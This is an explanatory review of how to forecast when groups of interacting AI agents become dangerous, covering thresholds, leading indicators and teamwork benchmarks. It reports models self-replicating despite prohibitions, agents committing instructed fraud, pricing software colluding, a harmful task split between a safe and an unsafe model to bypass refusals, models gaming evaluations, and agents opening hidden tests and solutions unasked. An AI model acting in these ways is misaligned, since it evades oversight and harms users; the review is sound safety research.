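# Forecasting when groups of interacting AI agents will become dangerous

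## What would count as a danger threshold for interacting AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system if their actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. For example, a team of agents that split a programming job within a company is a multi-agent system, and so are a thousand strangers' shopping agents bidding for the same concert tickets.

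Groups of interacting AI agents could at some point cause serious harm, and researchers want to know roughly when, early enough to act. A danger threshold is a stated level of harmful ability, under stated conditions, at which people stop treating a risk as negligible. An assessor (a developer, a government institute or an outside research group) can publish a verdict on whether a system has passed a danger threshold yet. Several developers' safety policies set such thresholds for single models, but there is much less guidance for groups. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which presents the results of a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, says that current governance and risk-management frameworks are not equipped for risks that arise at the level of the whole system.

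A danger threshold is hard to define partly because "dangerous" mixes up several quantities. Capability is what a system can do. Propensity is how often it does something without anyone asking. Exposure is how many agents run, how freely they can act, and whether they can reach one another.

An experiment in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) separates capability from propensity. The testers put each model in charge of an overloaded online service and never mentioned copying, though the model could relieve the load by launching more copies of itself. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 90% of trials. When the testers told it not to consume or interfere with the cluster's resources, the rate fell to 20%. When they also warned that failure would mean shutdown and replacement, the rate was 30%, but a difference of one trial in ten is hardly evidence that the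 warning mattered. Under the same prohibition, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 100% to zero, while Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, went only from 100% to 90%. The models' abilities were the same in every set of trials, so the drops after the prohibition reflect a change in propensity.

The remaining risk then grows with exposure, the number of groups running with the access that a harmful task requires. If N such groups run in a month, a share q of them attempt the task, and a share p of the attempts succeed, the expected number of incidents is N × q × p. For example, if there are 100,000 groups, one in 10,000 makes an attempt, and half of the attempts succeed (all invented figures), the expected number is five incidents a month. With a million groups it is fifty, even if the models' capabilities and behavior stay the same. If the groups all run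 on the same underlying model, their attempts may also cluster, which would make the worst month much worse without changing the average.

### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely used classification of these risks. It distinguishes three failure modes by the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

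Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but can't align their behaviour. In one demonstration, one driving model was trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

Conflict covers agents whose goals partly differ. It includes any outcome for which some alternative would have left one agent better off and none worse off. Overfishing is the textbook case. Hammond and colleagues use the example of a benchmark in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models share fisheries, pastures and the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

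Collusion is cooperation that someone else has good reason not to want. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and economists later found that it had raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. The software may have colluded without being told to, since it can learn that matching a rival's high price is profitable. However, the economists inferred the collusion from the margins, and the software was far simpler than a present-day agent.

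Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse. This makes danger hard to track with one number, because a rising score for how well agents work together would suggest less risk of miscoordination but more risk of collusion.

A group of agents might also have dangerous abilities that none of its members has, much as a termite colony can build a mound that a single termite can't. For example, a system that plans research, another that predicts the properties of molecules and a third that works out how to synthesise them might together design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. Hammond and colleagues call this emergence and acknowledge that it is speculative. In February 2025 they knew of no case among advanced agents that posed an obvious risk, but that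 was well before a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

They distinguish emergence from accumulation, in which the parts simply add up. Their example of accumulation is a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which a person divided a harmful programming task between a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model with its safeguards removed. Either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the pair succeeded 43% of the time. The distinction matters to a forecaster, even though it makes no difference to the victim. Someone who knows the parts well could have predicted the 43%, or at least suspected it, whereas emergent abilities are by definition hard to predict from the parts.

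### Why tests of single models leave the question open

Jones and colleagues' result shows that a group can fail even when each member passes on its own. Each model would have looked acceptable in a test of whether it can and will do the harmful task by itself. In the driving experiment, the group fails without any malice, since each driver correctly follows its own country's rules and the failure comes only from pairing them.

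Groups of agents can also become dangerous in other ways. An error rate that is tolerable in one agent can compound when agents act on each other's output. Agents built on the same model may all fail on the same input at once, which removes the protection a second opinion normally gives. An agent in a group also meets situations its testers never set up, because the other agents create them.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents", even when one organisation chooses every agent and gives them all compatible goals. The risks it describes in that case are mostly failures of reliability, such as agents misreading each other or reinforcing another agent's mistake instead of catching it. Agents with different owners and competing interests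 add strategic problems to these.

Single-model tests are still useful. A group of agents that can't write working code is unlikely to mount a serious cyberattack, however well its members work together. But these tests measure agents individually, so even if every agent passes, judging whether the group is dangerous requires measuring the group itself.

### A workable form of threshold

A list of failure modes is not yet a threshold. Reid and colleagues follow ordinary risk management here: a failure mode is the mechanism by which a system can fail, and a risk adds how probable the failure is and how bad. A threshold for groups has to pin down both, and something like this would do:

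*A group of agents completes harmful task T with probability at least p under conditions C, and a single agent with the same compute does not.*

Compute is the amount of calculation that the agents may use. If B is that budget, the condition is that P(T | group, C, B) ≥ p and P(T | single agent, C, B) < p. Someone has to choose T, C, B and p, and those choices can reverse the result.

In Shanghai AI Lab's test of collusion, which model was more dangerous depended on whether T was "defraud many people" or "defraud the person in this conversation". The testers built a simulated social media platform with a hundred ordinary users, all played by one mid-sized model, and ten malicious agents instructed to defraud them. The malicious agents could post publicly, message users privately, and confer among themselves. When DeepSeek-R1 played the malicious agents, 41% of the users lost money, compared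 with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4. But 76.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's private conversations with users ended in fraud, compared with 60.2% of DeepSeek-R1's.

The right p depends on how bad T is and on how many tries the group gets. A 5% chance per attempt becomes 64% over twenty independent attempts, so even a low p is alarming if failures have no consequences and go unnoticed. Ruling out a low success rate also takes many trials. A group that fails ten trials out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at the conventional 95% confidence level, and excluding a rate of 10% takes 29 straight failures. Shanghai AI Lab ran ten trials per model in its main replication experiment, which is typical when each trial is slow and expensive.

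C covers nearly everything else, including the number of agents, their tools, the channels between them, the defences and the time allowed. Time alone made a large difference in the fraud simulation. When the fraudsters ran on the model DeepSeek-V3, 13% of users had been defrauded after 50 steps and 18% after 100. In a population ten times the size, with the same ratio of fraudsters to users, the share rose from 7.4% to 16.5%. An assessor who stopped at 50 steps would have reported that the larger network was much safer, but most of that gap had closed by 100 steps. C also determines whether the test measures capability or propensity. These agents were instructed to commit fraud, so the results mostly measure capability, but they also partly reflect propensity because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused. Without that instruction in C, the same formula would measure propensity.

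The comparison is with a single agent given the same compute because ten agents use roughly ten times the compute of one and would get more done even without cooperating. In a related comparison by Shanghai AI Lab, ten DeepSeek-R1 agents defrauded 41% of users when they could cooperate and 17% when they could not. The paper presents this as compelling evidence that the model's success depends on collusion rather than individual ability. It is good evidence that cooperation more than doubled the share of users defrauded, but the experiment did not test whether one agent with ten agents' compute would have done as well. "The same compute" is also ambiguous, because agents working in parallel could use an equal budget in a tenth of the time, and some attacks depend on finishing before defenders react.

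The comparison can also mislead. If the single agent succeeds as well, the group has not crossed the threshold as written, but the situation is worse because the harm no longer requires a group. The clause is useful for attributing a danger to interaction, but assessors should never use it to clear a system, and those who use it also need a single-agent threshold for the same T.

The formula fits collusion and pooled abilities best. Miscoordination and conflict aren't tasks that anyone completes, so T has to be an outcome, such as a blocked ambulance or an empty lake. The natural baseline is then how often that outcome happens without the mismatch, as with the 2 failures in 40 above. The formula fits slow harms like the petrol margins worst, because they have no moment of completion. A threshold for them would probably have to be a rate, such as a percentage rise in prices over a year.

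### Whether to set a number at all

After this testing, Shanghai AI Lab set no threshold for collusion, which its summary table marks "N/A". Its framework uses yellow lines as early warnings that call for stronger safeguards, and red lines to mark outcomes so bad that development or deployment should stop. The lab proposes yellow lines at a safety score of 0.4 for self-replication and 0.8 for uncontrolled AI research, with lower scores meaning more danger.

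They class collusion as a systemic risk that arises when many organisations deploy similar models in connected settings, and that depends on how people have structured and governed those settings. The relation between a model's capability and the risk can't capture that dependence by itself. The same ten fraudulent agents could do very different amounts of harm on two sites, depending on the payment checks, the moderators and how wary the users are. The paper acknowledges that its simulation may not capture the authentication and friction of actual platforms.

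But the same argument seems to rule out a number for self-replication, where harm also depends on surroundings such as quotas, access controls and whoever is watching the cluster. The paper lists the gap between its test cluster and real ones as a limitation, yet it still proposes 0.4 and leaves only the red line undefined. It could have treated collusion the same way. If people and institutions matter, they belong in C, and a number can then apply to a platform with stated checks without applying to every platform.

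The stronger reason for a number has to do with what happens after the verdict. If "not yet dangerous" has no level attached, no later measurement can contradict it, and nobody has an obvious occasion to look again. Shanghai AI Lab's update of the same report (2026) names five areas of risk in its abstract, and collusion is not among them. A yellow line from 2025 would have given anyone who reran the fraud simulation on newer models something to compare the result with. (The laboratory and its partner Concordia AI have since issued a second version of the parent framework, dated July 2026 in the references of *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), so the refusal is best read as their position in 2025.)

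A number from a toy simulation looks more precise than it is. Developers may tune their models to land just on the safe side of it, and a good score may reassure people who should stay worried. These are strong reasons not to use the number as a certificate of safety, but much weaker reasons not to use it as a yellow line, where a false alarm leads to some extra testing and a few precautions, and a score on the safe side need not reassure anyone much.

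For the fraud simulation, a first attempt at a yellow line might be that agents defraud at least 20% of users when they cooperate, and at least twice the share they defraud without cooperation. DeepSeek-R1 would cross it, at 41% with cooperation and 17% without. Anyone choosing these thresholds today already knows that DeepSeek-R1 exceeds them, which is a weakness, but it would not apply to the next model tested if the thresholds stay fixed.

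## What makes a measurement a leading indicator?

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before a system crosses the danger threshold, early enough for someone to act. The lead time is the interval between the indicator's signal and the crossing. A yellow line shows when a system has reached a stated level, but by then there may be little time left to act. Researchers have proposed many leading indicators for groups of agents, from teamwork scores to counts of real incidents. Most have obvious appeal, but that doesn't show that they give usable warning.

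### Tests for an indicator

A leading indicator needs some link to the threshold, preferably a causal one. For example, coding ability has to come before a serious cyberattack. A mere correlation can disappear as soon as developers change how they build models. But a causal link isn't enough. Once nearly every model can write working code, that ability no longer helps an assessor tell dangerous groups from the rest.

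An indicator's lead time has to cover both the delay before anyone notices the signal and the time needed to respond. Suppose an assessor runs a test every six months, and new safeguards take three months to put in place. If the signal first appears the day after a test, the safeguards won't be ready for almost nine months, so a lead time of eight months is too short. Lead time can also shrink as abilities improve faster, even if the indicator stays just as accurate. A signal that always appears one doubling of some ability before the threshold gives a year's notice when the ability doubles every twelve months, but only four months' notice when it doubles every four.

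An indicator can miss a crossing, or it can raise a false alarm by signaling when no crossing follows. Lowering the level that counts as a signal reduces misses but causes more false alarms. For a yellow line that is often worthwhile, at least until people start to ignore the alarms.

The link should also hold across several generations of models, since an indicator that worked once may have worked by luck. This is hard to check for groups of agents because there have been few generations of capable agents and very few cases of serious harm to compare the indicator with. Any estimate of an indicator's hit rate today is therefore largely a guess.

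Finally, the measurement has to keep working once people know that it matters. Developers can tune a model to score just on the safe side of a threshold, or make little effort to draw out its best performance. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. And if models already complete 97% of a test's tasks, the score can hardly rise further, however much their ability improves.

### How much a signal or a silence should change the estimate

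A worked example shows how misses and false alarms affect a forecast. Say an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that groups of agents will cross a certain threshold within a year. A signal appears in 60% of the worlds where they do cross it (the dangerous worlds) and in 10% of the worlds where they don't (the safe worlds). All these figures are invented. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, then yields:

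P(danger | signal) = (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.030 / 0.125 = 24%

P(danger | no signal) = (0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.020 / 0.875 ≈ 2.3%

In a thousand such worlds, 50 are dangerous, and the signal appears in 30 of them. It also appears in 95 of the 950 safe worlds, so about three-quarters of the alarms are false, even though the signal is six times as likely to appear in a dangerous world as in a safe one. That factor of six is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the initial odds of danger by it is a quicker way to get the same answer. Odds of 1 to 19 become 6 to 19, which is a 24% chance of danger when the signal appears.

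The absence of a signal also has a likelihood ratio, here 0.40 / 0.90, or about 0.44, so it cuts the risk by only a little more than half. This indicator misses 20 of the 50 dangerous worlds, and an assessor who sees no signal could be in one of them. If the assessor had started from 20% instead of 5%, seeing no signal would leave the risk at 10%, twice the 5% that looked worrying in the original example.

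Several indicators that give no warning are more reassuring than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. If two independent indicators of this quality give no warning, the risk falls from 5% to about 1%. But if both fail to warn because the testers made too little effort to draw out the models' abilities, the second adds almost nothing to the first. Gaming also makes the absence of a warning less reassuring. If developers' efforts to look safe cut an indicator's hit rate from 60% to 30%, the absence of a warning from it lowers the risk only to 3.9%.

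### Value of information and conditional trees

Choosing between indicators requires a way to compare them before anyone knows what they will show. The likelihood ratio is a poor guide because it ignores how likely the signal is to appear at all. A better measure is the value of information, which is how much uncertainty an answer would remove on average. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as:

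VOI = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Here p is the current probability of danger, q is the probability that the signal appears, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of danger with and without the signal. For a probability x, the uncertainty H(x) is −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Dividing the VOI by H(p) gives the share of the uncertainty that the indicator would remove.

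The table applies the formula to the worked example and to two other invented indicators, each with the same 5% starting risk.

| Indicator | Signal in dangerous worlds | Signal in safe worlds | Risk after a signal | Risk after silence | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60% | 10% | 24% | 2.3% | 17% |
| Rare but dramatic | 20% | 1% | 51% | 4.1% | 9% |
| Sensitive but noisy | 95% | 40% | 11% | 0.4% | 17% |

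The rare signal has a likelihood ratio of 20, far above the others, but its value of information is about half theirs because it hardly ever appears. The worked example and the noisy indicator have the same value of information, but they suit different jobs, which that measure doesn't capture. An assessor who wants to justify a verdict of "not yet dangerous" should prefer the noisy indicator, because its absence is meaningful evidence for that verdict.

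The "conditional trees" method gets the probabilities from interviews. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed it at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and describe it in *Conditional Trees*. They tried it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, interviewing 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. Each interviewee first estimated the risk of extinction. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change their estimate a lot, typically at three dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. For each event, they gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. The events form the branches of a tree, and each branch ends in a different probability of extinction.

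Question writers turned these events into 75 yes-or-no questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the extinction risk. They spent about a minute on each question in a first round, then about twenty minutes on each question the researchers kept. They also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

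Nine of the thirteen interview questions in this comparison were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among those due to resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but that result was not statistically significant.

Even with their ninefold advantage, the interview questions removed little uncertainty. The best one would have removed 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. By roughly the same measure, the invented indicator with a 60% hit rate removes 17%, so it may well be better than anything an assessor will find. The popular questions were also a fairly weak comparison, because nobody had chosen them for being informative.

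The top-ranked question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. Such an event might be a leading indicator of extinction, but for most danger thresholds it would be the harm being forecast. Value of information doesn't account for lead time, so anyone who uses it to rank indicators has to set a deadline separately.

A deeper weakness is that the rankings depend on eight people's guesses about how they would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues propose to check whether forecasters really do update as they expected once the questions start to resolve in 2030. The quick first round was not a reliable filter either. The researchers kept one question drawn at random from the bottom half as a check, and the experts who later rated it placed it second among the 2030 questions. (The four most informative questions are open to anyone on Metaculus'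 *Conditional Trees* (2024), where visitors can forecast the risk of extinction with and without each event.)

Dai and colleagues measured real changes of belief instead of imagined ones. They gave eight AI models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked them to write a sub-question for each that would be settled within a 30-day window. They compared the original question's market price in the 24 hours before and after the answer to the sub-question became known. The three strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, narrowly beat a baseline with random timing, and the weaker models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from it. Newer models or human experts may do better, but the result suggests that informative questions are hard to find even a month ahead, let alone several years.

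The study also shows why nobody can score a single indicator after the fact. A question resolves either yes or no, so we never learn how the market would have reacted to the other answer. Dai and colleagues address this by averaging over hundreds of questions. But an assessor of agent groups has only a handful of indicators and one history to test them on.

### Critical slowing down

Ecologists have long wanted a warning signal that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about a particular lake or fishery. Their main candidate is critical slowing down, which means that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) illustrates this with a ball in a well. Small knocks push the ball up the side, and it rolls back. As the system approaches the tipping point, the well flattens, so the ball moves further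 from the bottom and takes longer to return.

A simple model shows what to measure. Let x be the distance from the normal state, and let φ be the fraction of a disturbance that remains one time step later:

x at the next step = φ × (x now) + a new random disturbance

As a system nears a tipping point, φ approaches 1. φ equals the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the next. If s² is the variance of the random disturbances, the variance of x is s² / (1 − φ²), so it rises from 1.3 to 5.3 to 50 times s² as φ goes from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99. An analyst watches for autocorrelation and variance to rise together before the system tips.

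The method has had at least one impressive success. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored an untouched neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* treats shallow lakes as the ecosystems where theory gives the most reason to expect the method to work.

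The wider record is discouraging, however, even for lakes, where O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) found that the signals are of limited use (*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*). Some kinds of sudden transition may give no warning, according to *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012). Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals but never undergo a sudden transition. The early optimism may partly reflect selection. Kefi (2013) points out that the search for indicators had mostly focused on model systems that do shift catastrophically, and such a sample can't show how often the indicators give false alarms.

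Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested directly for false alarms in a study of honey bees, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. They first checked that mathematical models of bee colonies have a tipping point with slowing down before it. They then simulated one of the models to see how much data an analyst would need to detect a signal. With a year of measurements, no lasting signal reached statistical significance, however often they sampled. In a simulated record of 10,000 days, a signal became detectable after about 1,600 days, far longer than beekeepers can wait.

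They also had temperature records from ten real hives in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, and five were treated and survived. They scored each indicator by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen collapsing hive as more at risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5. Variance scored 0.32 on daily averages and 0.53 on readings taken every 20 minutes, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. Average temperature, which doesn't measure slowing down, did best at 0.57 and 0.66. But with only five hives in each group, a useless indicator would score below 0.3 or above 0.7 about three times in ten, so all of these results are compatible with chance.

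Proverbio and colleagues set an alert level for average temperature, their best indicator. With 20-minute readings, the alert went off in all ten hives. With daily averages, it went off in all five healthy hives but only three of the five that later collapsed. The likelihood ratios are 1 and 0.6, so at face value an alert was either no evidence of collapse or slight evidence against it. But alerts in healthy hives tended to come closer to the usual autumn drop in temperature, so an alert's timing may carry some information. The researchers couldn't calculate a true lead time because they didn't know exactly when the colonies died.

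In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for slowing down in simulated small communities of AI agents running on GPT-4o. The agents worked in shared factories, could give each other resources or attack each other, and dropped out if they couldn't cover their daily upkeep. The researchers changed the agents' values through their instructions and estimated how far the healthy population was from tipping into collapse. When they removed benevolence, that distance fell from 19.0 agents to 5.4, and the lag-1 autocorrelation of the population rose from 0.985 to 0.993. When they removed attachment to tradition instead, the distance grew to 21.4 and the autocorrelation fell to 0.958.

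If the simple model holds, a disturbance takes about 1 / (1 − φ) steps to fade, so the difference between 0.985 and 0.993 more than doubles that time, from 67 simulated days to 143. A fourth condition, without the desire for power, also fits the pattern. However, Zhang and colleagues compared separate communities after the fact. They did not follow one community towards collapse to see whether the autocorrelation rose early enough to warn of it, or count false alarms. They describe their use of these concepts as an empirical diagnostic and caution that the thresholds for collapse depend on the model. The collapse they studied was also the agents' own extinction, which is hardly the main danger that agents pose to people.

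Agent populations are in some ways easier to study than bees. Their operators can log every action, and researchers can rerun the same population with and without added pressure, much as the ecologists kept an untouched lake for comparison. The length of record an analyst needs depends largely on how quickly the system recovers, so a market of trading agents that recovers within minutes might supply enough data in days.

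The theory also requires a stable state that weakens gradually, which limits its use more severely. If a developer replaces the model behind thousands of agents overnight, the theory predicts no slowing down before the sudden shock. Agents can also learn to collude, or gain a new ability by pooling their skills, without any stable state weakening first. The method seems most promising for a running market or a shared resource where the number of agents rises slowly. It offers little help in forecasting when groups of agents will first be able to carry out a harmful task.

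## Are AI agents getting better at working together?

An ability that arrives with a new model isn't preceded by the kind of warning signs ecologists look for in a lake, so assessors have to measure the ability itself. Teamwork is a natural place to start, because a group can do more than its members working separately only if they divide the work sensibly or share what they know.

Researchers measure teamwork in four main ways. The simplest is the share of tasks that a team completes. A stricter measure compares the team with a single agent under the same limit on tokens, the word-sized chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The third is how much of the agents' separate work ends up in a common product, and the fourth is whether a group uses a fact that only one member knows.

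### Separating teamwork from individual skill

A team's success rate is weak evidence of how well its agents work together. Suppose two agents each write half of a program. Each half works with probability a, and two working halves fit together with probability c, so the team succeeds with probability a² × c. If a better model raises a from 60% to 90% while c stays at 50%, the team's success rate rises from 18% to about 40%, although the agents cooperate no better.

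Researchers usually address this problem by also giving the whole job to a single agent, for comparison. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did so in *CooperBench*, using 652 programming tasks, each of which involved adding two features to the same code. The features are compatible but usually overlap. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, with one feature each and free to message each other, succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both. The researchers call this shortfall the coordination gap.

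Unfortunately, the gap also depends on individual skill. It was widest on moderately difficult tasks and narrower on very easy and very hard ones. If a model improves only at programming, its gap could therefore widen or shrink, depending on how hard the tasks are for it.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating teamwork. Its benchmark has 155 pairs of programming requests. In a contradictory pair, the obvious solutions clash, but a more careful design satisfies both requests. In a complementary pair, the code written for one request has to connect correctly to the code written for the other. The table shows how often Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests on the 85 pairs the researchers gave it.

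| Condition | Contradictory pairs | Complementary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent, with access to the scoring tests | 98% | 100% |
| Two agents taking turns | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Same, each with access to its own scoring tests | 38% | not run |
| Two agents at once, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 60% |
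| Two agents at once, free to message | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, messaging and told each other's request | 56% | 83% |

When agents can run the scoring tests, they can keep correcting their work until it passes, which removes most of the difference in individual skill. A single agent then solves nearly all the contradictory pairs, but two agents working at the same time still fail on most of them. Even without access to the tests, in 58% of two simultaneous agents' failures on these pairs, each half passed its own tests and only the combination failed.

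The messages did not help much. Agents usually raised the right subjects, but they often read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then didn't carry it out. Taking turns and telling each agent what the other had to do each worked far better. Anyone who deliberately organises a group of agents can do both, at least if the group is small, so the 16% isn't an upper limit on what two such agents can do.

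The amount of merged work can overstate how well agents work together. In 53% of the failures on complementary pairs, the two halves merged without conflict but didn't work, typically because the agents had chosen different names or data formats. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) runs hidden tests after a clean merge to catch these failures.

### When extra agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the closest thing to a general test of whether a group of agents beats a single agent with the same compute. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each as a single agent and in four kinds of team, ranging from agents that never communicate to agents that answer to a coordinator and also talk to each other. They compared 260 combinations across six benchmarks, with compute matched throughout.

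On average the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results varied widely by task. The best result was an 80.8% improvement in financial analysis, where one agent could study regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. The worst was a 70% decline on planning tasks set in the game Minecraft. One of those tasks took a single agent three steps. A team split it up so that one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the only necessary work.

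Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In a separate check on two benchmarks, the rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But the statistical support is weaker than this suggests, because the term for the rule in their model was no longer significant once they accounted for all the data coming from only six benchmarks.

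If the rule is even roughly right, the gain from teamwork will be hard to track. Models will eventually score above 45% on any fixed benchmark, and the teams' advantage will then disappear from the scores even if the agents are no worse at cooperating. Teams would still have an advantage on tasks that single agents mostly fail, which are also the tasks where a group could become dangerous first.

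The fitted model correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held out from the fitting. But it explains only about 37% of the variation in success rates, and it predicts poorly on benchmarks that weren't used to fit it, so it is more useful for choosing a team design than for predicting how often the team will succeed.

The experiments also used small budgets, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial. Kim and colleagues found that splitting this budget among more than three or four agents left each one too few tokens to reason well. Real systems often use larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that Anthropic's multi-agent research tool beat a single agent by 90% on an internal test while using 3.75 times as many tokens.

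Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes an experiment with more than five thousand times the budget of Kim and colleagues' trials. Forty-five agents, each with its own virtual machine and the same prompt, looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws. Independent agents using the same model, each assigned a section of code, found 21.

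The group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million, which still leaves about ten flaws per million tokens against three. But the independent agents had instructions to search only the projects' core directories, and about half of the group's finds lay elsewhere. Within the core directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. (Taking "half" literally gives five per million against three, which isn't much of a difference when there is a single run of each.)

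Only 12 flaws were on both lists, so the methods seem to complement each other. The agents in the group also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such specialisation to overtake uncoordinated searching, but the experiment can't establish that, because the group had both a forum and the freedom to look wherever it liked. A run with 45 agents that had the freedom but no forum would separate the effects of the two.

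The same arrangement on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, which suggests that much of the 266 reflects the individual agents' ability. A low coordination score therefore offers little reassurance, because searching for flaws splits easily into independent pieces, and large numbers of agents can do it even if they cooperate badly.

### Groups of up to eighty agents

The work of building one large piece of software is harder to split among agents. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend twelve hours making a text-based fantasy browser game. Each group ran on one of five Claude models and shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers measured the fraction of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that each group had merged by the end. They also measured code sharing, which is high when an agent mostly contributes to files that others have written and zero when it never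 touches a shared file.

The two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked in the same files but merged little of what they wrote. In the groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests and left most unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because their agents each kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, both merged its work and shared code. All five models produced bad games.

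Opus 4.8's result is consistent with its 16% on contradictory pairs, where Mediratta and colleagues forced both agents to change the same code. A model that has learned to avoid other agents' work will look much improved in a large, loosely structured project but still do badly when the agents depend on each other.

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, logged the messages and file activity of agent teams in 1,902 runs, all on Claude Sonnet 4.6. On one task, each agent started with part of a specification, and the team had to reconstruct the whole. Every run in that comparison succeeded at every team size, so the success rate alone would not have shown that pairs sent about 6 messages per run and teams of eight sent 71.

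More talk did not mean better teamwork, however. In an eight-step calculation, teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten, and teams of eight failed in all ten. Every failure came from the question of whether to round at each step or once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent handled both steps involved. In the teams of eight, two agents each had half the answer in their instructions, and they never settled the question, even though rounding came up in all ten runs.

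Naming one agent as coordinator did not reliably improve success. Anthropic's game-building agents also did no better when the prompt appointed a chief executive or assigned roles.

These measurements are also noisy. Destefanis and Aste collected data on many of their team configurations twice, with identical prompts and the same model. On the shared-specification task, how much the agents messaged differed significantly between the two rounds in 13 of 27 configurations, in one case by a factor of fifteen. An assessor who tested an old model once and a new model once could easily mistake such a difference for progress.

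Success rates can also mislead because a team that has seen the hidden tests or the reference solution may pass without coordinating. In the main experiment, agents opened the tests in 234 runs and the solution in 77, without being asked. When the researchers replaced the real files with decoys, agents opened the decoy test file in 80% of 244 further runs. The main findings still held when the affected runs were excluded.

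### Facts that only one member knows

The hidden-profile task, a test from psychology, depends much less on programming skill. The facts that every group member has favour the wrong choice, and the right choice becomes clear only when members pool what each of them knows privately. Stasser and Titus introduced the task in 1985 to study human groups, which often fail it. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turned it into a benchmark of 65 tasks for AI agents.

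Anthropic ran its own version, in which groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. Each model played 400 rounds. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so discussion was leading the weaker groups to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%, so the groups' errors came almost entirely from failing to pool information.

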